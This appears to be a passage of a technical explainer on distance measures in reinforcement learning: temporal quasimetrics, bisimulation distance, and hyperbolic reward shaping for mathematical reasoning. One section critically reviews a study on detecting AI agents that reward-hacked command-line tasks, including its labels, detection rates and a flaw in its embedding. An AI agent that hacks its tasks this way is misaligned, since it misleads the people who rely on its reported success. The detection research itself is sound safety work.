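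Temporal distance obeys the triangle inequality because the shortest route from $s$ to $g$ cannot be longer than a route through a third state. It is not symmetric, so it is a quasimetric. Suppose a robot stands on a ledge at $P$, four steps from its goal $G$ on the same ledge. The floor $F$ is one step down from anywhere on the ledge, and the stairs from $F$ lead back to $P$ in eight steps.

| From | To | Steps |
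|---|---|---|
| $P$ | $G$ | 4 |
| $G$ | $F$ | 1 |
| $F$ | $G$ | 12 |

Stepping off the ledge takes the robot from 4 steps away to 12, so it should lose 8 points. A cosine or Euclidean distance between $F$ and $G$ must be the same in both directions. If the training data contain many falls and few climbs, that distance may be close to 1, and stepping off the ledge then appears to bring the robot 3 steps closer to the goal. Averaging the two directions gives a distance of 6.5, so the robot does lose points for the fall, but only 2.5 instead of 8.

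Adding a bias for each state, which can reproduce many of the asymmetries in human similarity judgements, cannot reproduce a cycle of asymmetries. A one-way loop from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$ has such a cycle, since each place is one step from the next and two steps from the one before. A network can represent such distances with the formula

$$d(x,y)=\max_i\,\max\big(f_i(y)-f_i(x),\,0\big),$$

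where the $f_i$ are learned functions. It obeys the triangle inequality because $f_i(z)-f_i(x)$ is the sum of $f_i(y)-f_i(x)$ and $f_i(z)-f_i(y)$. With enough functions it can represent the shortest distances between any finite set of states. One sets $f_i(x)$ to the distance from state $i$ to $x$, and the maximum then occurs when $i$ is the starting state. For the loop, these functions give 1 from $A$ to $B$ and 2 from $B$ to $A$.

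Quasimetric learning fits such a function to recorded behaviour without measuring any long distance directly:

1. For every recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training requires $d(s,s')\le1$.
2. By the triangle inequality, $d(s,g)$ then cannot exceed the length of any chain of recorded steps from $s$ to $g$.
3. Training also pushes the distance between randomly chosen pairs of states as high as these limits allow.
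4. The largest distances that satisfy all the limits are the lengths of the shortest recorded chains.

The chain can combine different recordings. If one shows a robot walking from $F$ to the stairs in five steps and another shows a robot walking from the stairs to $G$ in seven, the distance from $F$ to $G$ is at most 12 steps, even though no recording shows the whole journey.

The argument in steps 1 to 4 holds only if actions have predictable outcomes. Suppose a jammed door opens on one push in ten. The expected number of pushes is 10, but the data contain a push that opened it, so the first rule sets the distance to at most 1. An agent trained on this distance would underestimate the number of steps needed for routes that depend on luck. Temporal distance also counts only steps. By this measure, a route through a shelf of glasses is better than a route around the shelf if it is one step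 shorter, so a developer who cares about the glasses has to add a separate penalty.

### States with the same prospects

Bisimulation distance compares states by the rewards that can follow from them. For states $s$ and $t$, a common form is

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big[\,|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward for action $a$. The second is the discounted distance between the two distributions of next states. The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. $W_d$ uses $d$ to measure that movement, so the definition of $d$ is recursive.

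Take two states, $A$ with a reward of 1 and $B$ with a reward of 0, a single action and $\gamma=0.9$. $A$ always leads back to $A$. The distance depends on where $B$ leads:

- If $B$ always leads back to $B$, the next states are again $A$ and $B$, so $d=1+0.9d$ and $d=10$.
- If $B$ leads to $A$ half of the time, half of its probability already matches, so $d=1+0.9\times0.5\,d$ and $d\approx1.82$.
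- If $B$ always leads to $A$, only the immediate difference remains and $d=1$.

In each case $d$ equals the difference between the two states' expected discounted rewards. In general, $d$ is an upper bound on that difference under the best policy, so it is useful for deciding which states an agent can treat alike.

The distance ignores everything that never affects a reward. Two views of a room that differ only in the colour of the walls are at distance zero, even though the cosine between their image embeddings may be well below 1. But if the reward omits something that matters, the distance ignores that too. A new task can change every distance while the world stays the same. If the new task gives $A$ and $B$ equal rewards, the equation for the first case becomes $d=0.9d$, so $d=0$. When rewards are rare, an agent that has not yet received one has no data to distinguish any state from any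 other, and the estimated distances can collapse to zero.

Bisimulation distance is a poor substitute for temporal distance as a reward for reaching a place, because two identical rooms at opposite ends of a building can have a bisimulation distance of zero and still be a thousand steps apart. Computing it also requires an existing reward function, so it can help an agent learn a task but cannot specify one.

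Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, planned to use a bisimulation distance to recognise AI agents that had cheated on command-line tasks. Their encoder gives each record of an agent's work a vector of length 1. Training fits the Euclidean distance between two vectors to the number of yes-or-no labels on which the two records differ. The three labels are whether the agent received the reward, whether it hacked the task and whether its prompt had told it to hack. They dropped the bisimulation distance's term for next states before using it, because reward similarity alone already separated the classes.

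That separation is less surprising because one of the three training labels is the hacking label. A linear classifier on the embeddings still caught 83 per cent of hacks in tasks absent from training and falsely flagged 5 per cent of honest records. The study did not compare versions with and without the next-state term, so it does not show that the term is useless. The experiment is also a weak test of bisimulation because each record is a finished piece of work, with no next state to compare.

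Clusters in the embedding did not reveal hacking either. In an earlier version, Belenky and colleagues clustered the embeddings, asked a language model to name the clusters and trained again with the names as extra labels. The clusters had an adjusted mutual information of 0.054 with the hacking label, where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match. They concluded that the clusters reflected the naming prompt and abandoned the method.

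The target distances in the final version form a valid metric, but no Euclidean embedding can reproduce them, a problem the paper does not mention. The data contain four combinations of labels. Agents that were told to hack but solved the task honestly differ by one label from each of the other three groups, and those three differ from one another by two labels. The target distances are 0.67 for one difference and 1.33 for two. The first group would therefore have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of the other three, which is impossible when those three are at different points.

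### Hyperbolic distance to a correct answer

Reasoning in steps produces a tree, since each partial solution can continue in several ways. The number of branches grows exponentially with depth, while the room in a Euclidean space of fixed dimension grows much more slowly. Hyperbolic space has exponentially growing room. In the Poincaré ball, a common model of it, all points lie inside a ball of radius 1 and distances grow without limit towards the edge:

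$$d(\mathbf u,\mathbf v)=\mathrm{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{2\lVert\mathbf u-\mathbf v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert\mathbf u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2)}\right).$$

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used this distance to reward steps in mathematical reasoning. They averaged a language model's hidden vectors for each partial solution, subtracted the average for the prompt and squeezed the result into the ball, so that the prompt sits at the centre. A program checked the final answers. Each partial solution $i$ then received a potential

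$$V(i)=\frac{d_{\text{root}}}{d_{\text{root}}+d_{\text{goal}}},$$

where $d_{\text{root}}$ is its distance from the prompt and $d_{\text{goal}}$ its distance from the nearest correct solution in the tree. The potential is 0 at the prompt and 1 at a correct solution, and the reward for a step is the increase in $V$.

The researchers compared this with the same formula using Euclidean distance, and with a "sparse" reward of 1 for every step on the way to some correct answer. The table shows accuracy on two American mathematics competitions and on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

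| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 18.4 | 16.7 | 77.4 |
| Euclidean | 13.3 | 10.0 | 70.5 |
| Hyperbolic | 30.0 | 26.7 | 79.6 |

Xia and colleagues credit the hyperbolic distance with keeping deep branches apart, but there may be a simpler explanation. The training method adjusts each complete solution according to a single total, which the paper gets by "aggregating" the step rewards. If that means adding them, the intermediate values cancel and the total is $V$ at the end of the solution. Every correct solution then gets 1 under either distance, so in this part of the training the geometry affects only how much credit wrong solutions receive.

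The two distances give very different credit to near misses. Suppose a correct and a wrong solution both have vectors of length 3 before squeezing. The credit for the wrong one depends on the angle between them:

| Angle to the correct solution | Euclidean credit | Hyperbolic credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 20° | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 90° | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 180° | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A wrong solution that differs from a correct one by a single error may well have a similar vector. A reward based on Euclidean distance then gives it almost full credit, so the reward barely distinguishes the two. Hyperbolic distance gives all wrong solutions roughly similar credit, much as a sparse reward for correct answers would. This difference would explain why the Euclidean version did even worse than the sparse one.

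The comparison doesn't include a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sparse reward differs from this because, if the step rewards add up, a correct two-step solution earns 2, while a wrong one that followed a correct route for four steps earns 4. The closest substitute for the missing baseline is ToRL, another reinforcement learning method, which also lets the same base model use tools but doesn't use hyperbolic distances. It scored 26.7, 26.7 and 77.8 on the three tests, within 3.3 points of the hyperbolic method on each, although the two training procedures differ in other ways.

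The Euclidean version was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers measured its distances after squeezing the points into the ball. If a correct solution is at length 3 and a partial solution is halfway along a straight line to it, the partial solution has a potential of 0.5 under either hyperbolic distance or Euclidean distance before squeezing. Euclidean distance after squeezing gives 0.91, so most of the apparent progress comes early. These intermediate values matter because the method also trains a linear layer to predict $V$ from the hidden vectors, and the gradients from this prediction change the whole network. In a separate test, blocking those gradients lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.4 to 67.2 per cent.

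The advantage of hyperbolic distance also depends on scale. If all vectors were 30 times shorter, the wrong solution at 20 degrees would get a hyperbolic credit of 0.74, the same as its Euclidean credit. Xia and colleagues divide the vectors by the square root of their dimension before squeezing them, and use only this scaling in the comparison.

The geometry accounts for only part of the headline rise from 66.0 to 88.2 per cent on MATH-500. The base model scored 73.8 with tools, and training with the hyperbolic reward brought it to 79.6. The rest came from searching through many partial solutions at test time, guided by the linear layer. Replacing the sparse reward with the hyperbolic one raised the score by 2.2 points on this benchmark and by 10 to 12 points on the AIME tests, but each AIME test has only 30 problems, and the paper gives no error bars or repeated training runs for the comparison.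 The geometry may also have improved the search, since the linear layer learned from hyperbolic potentials, but the researchers did not test the search with a layer trained on either alternative.
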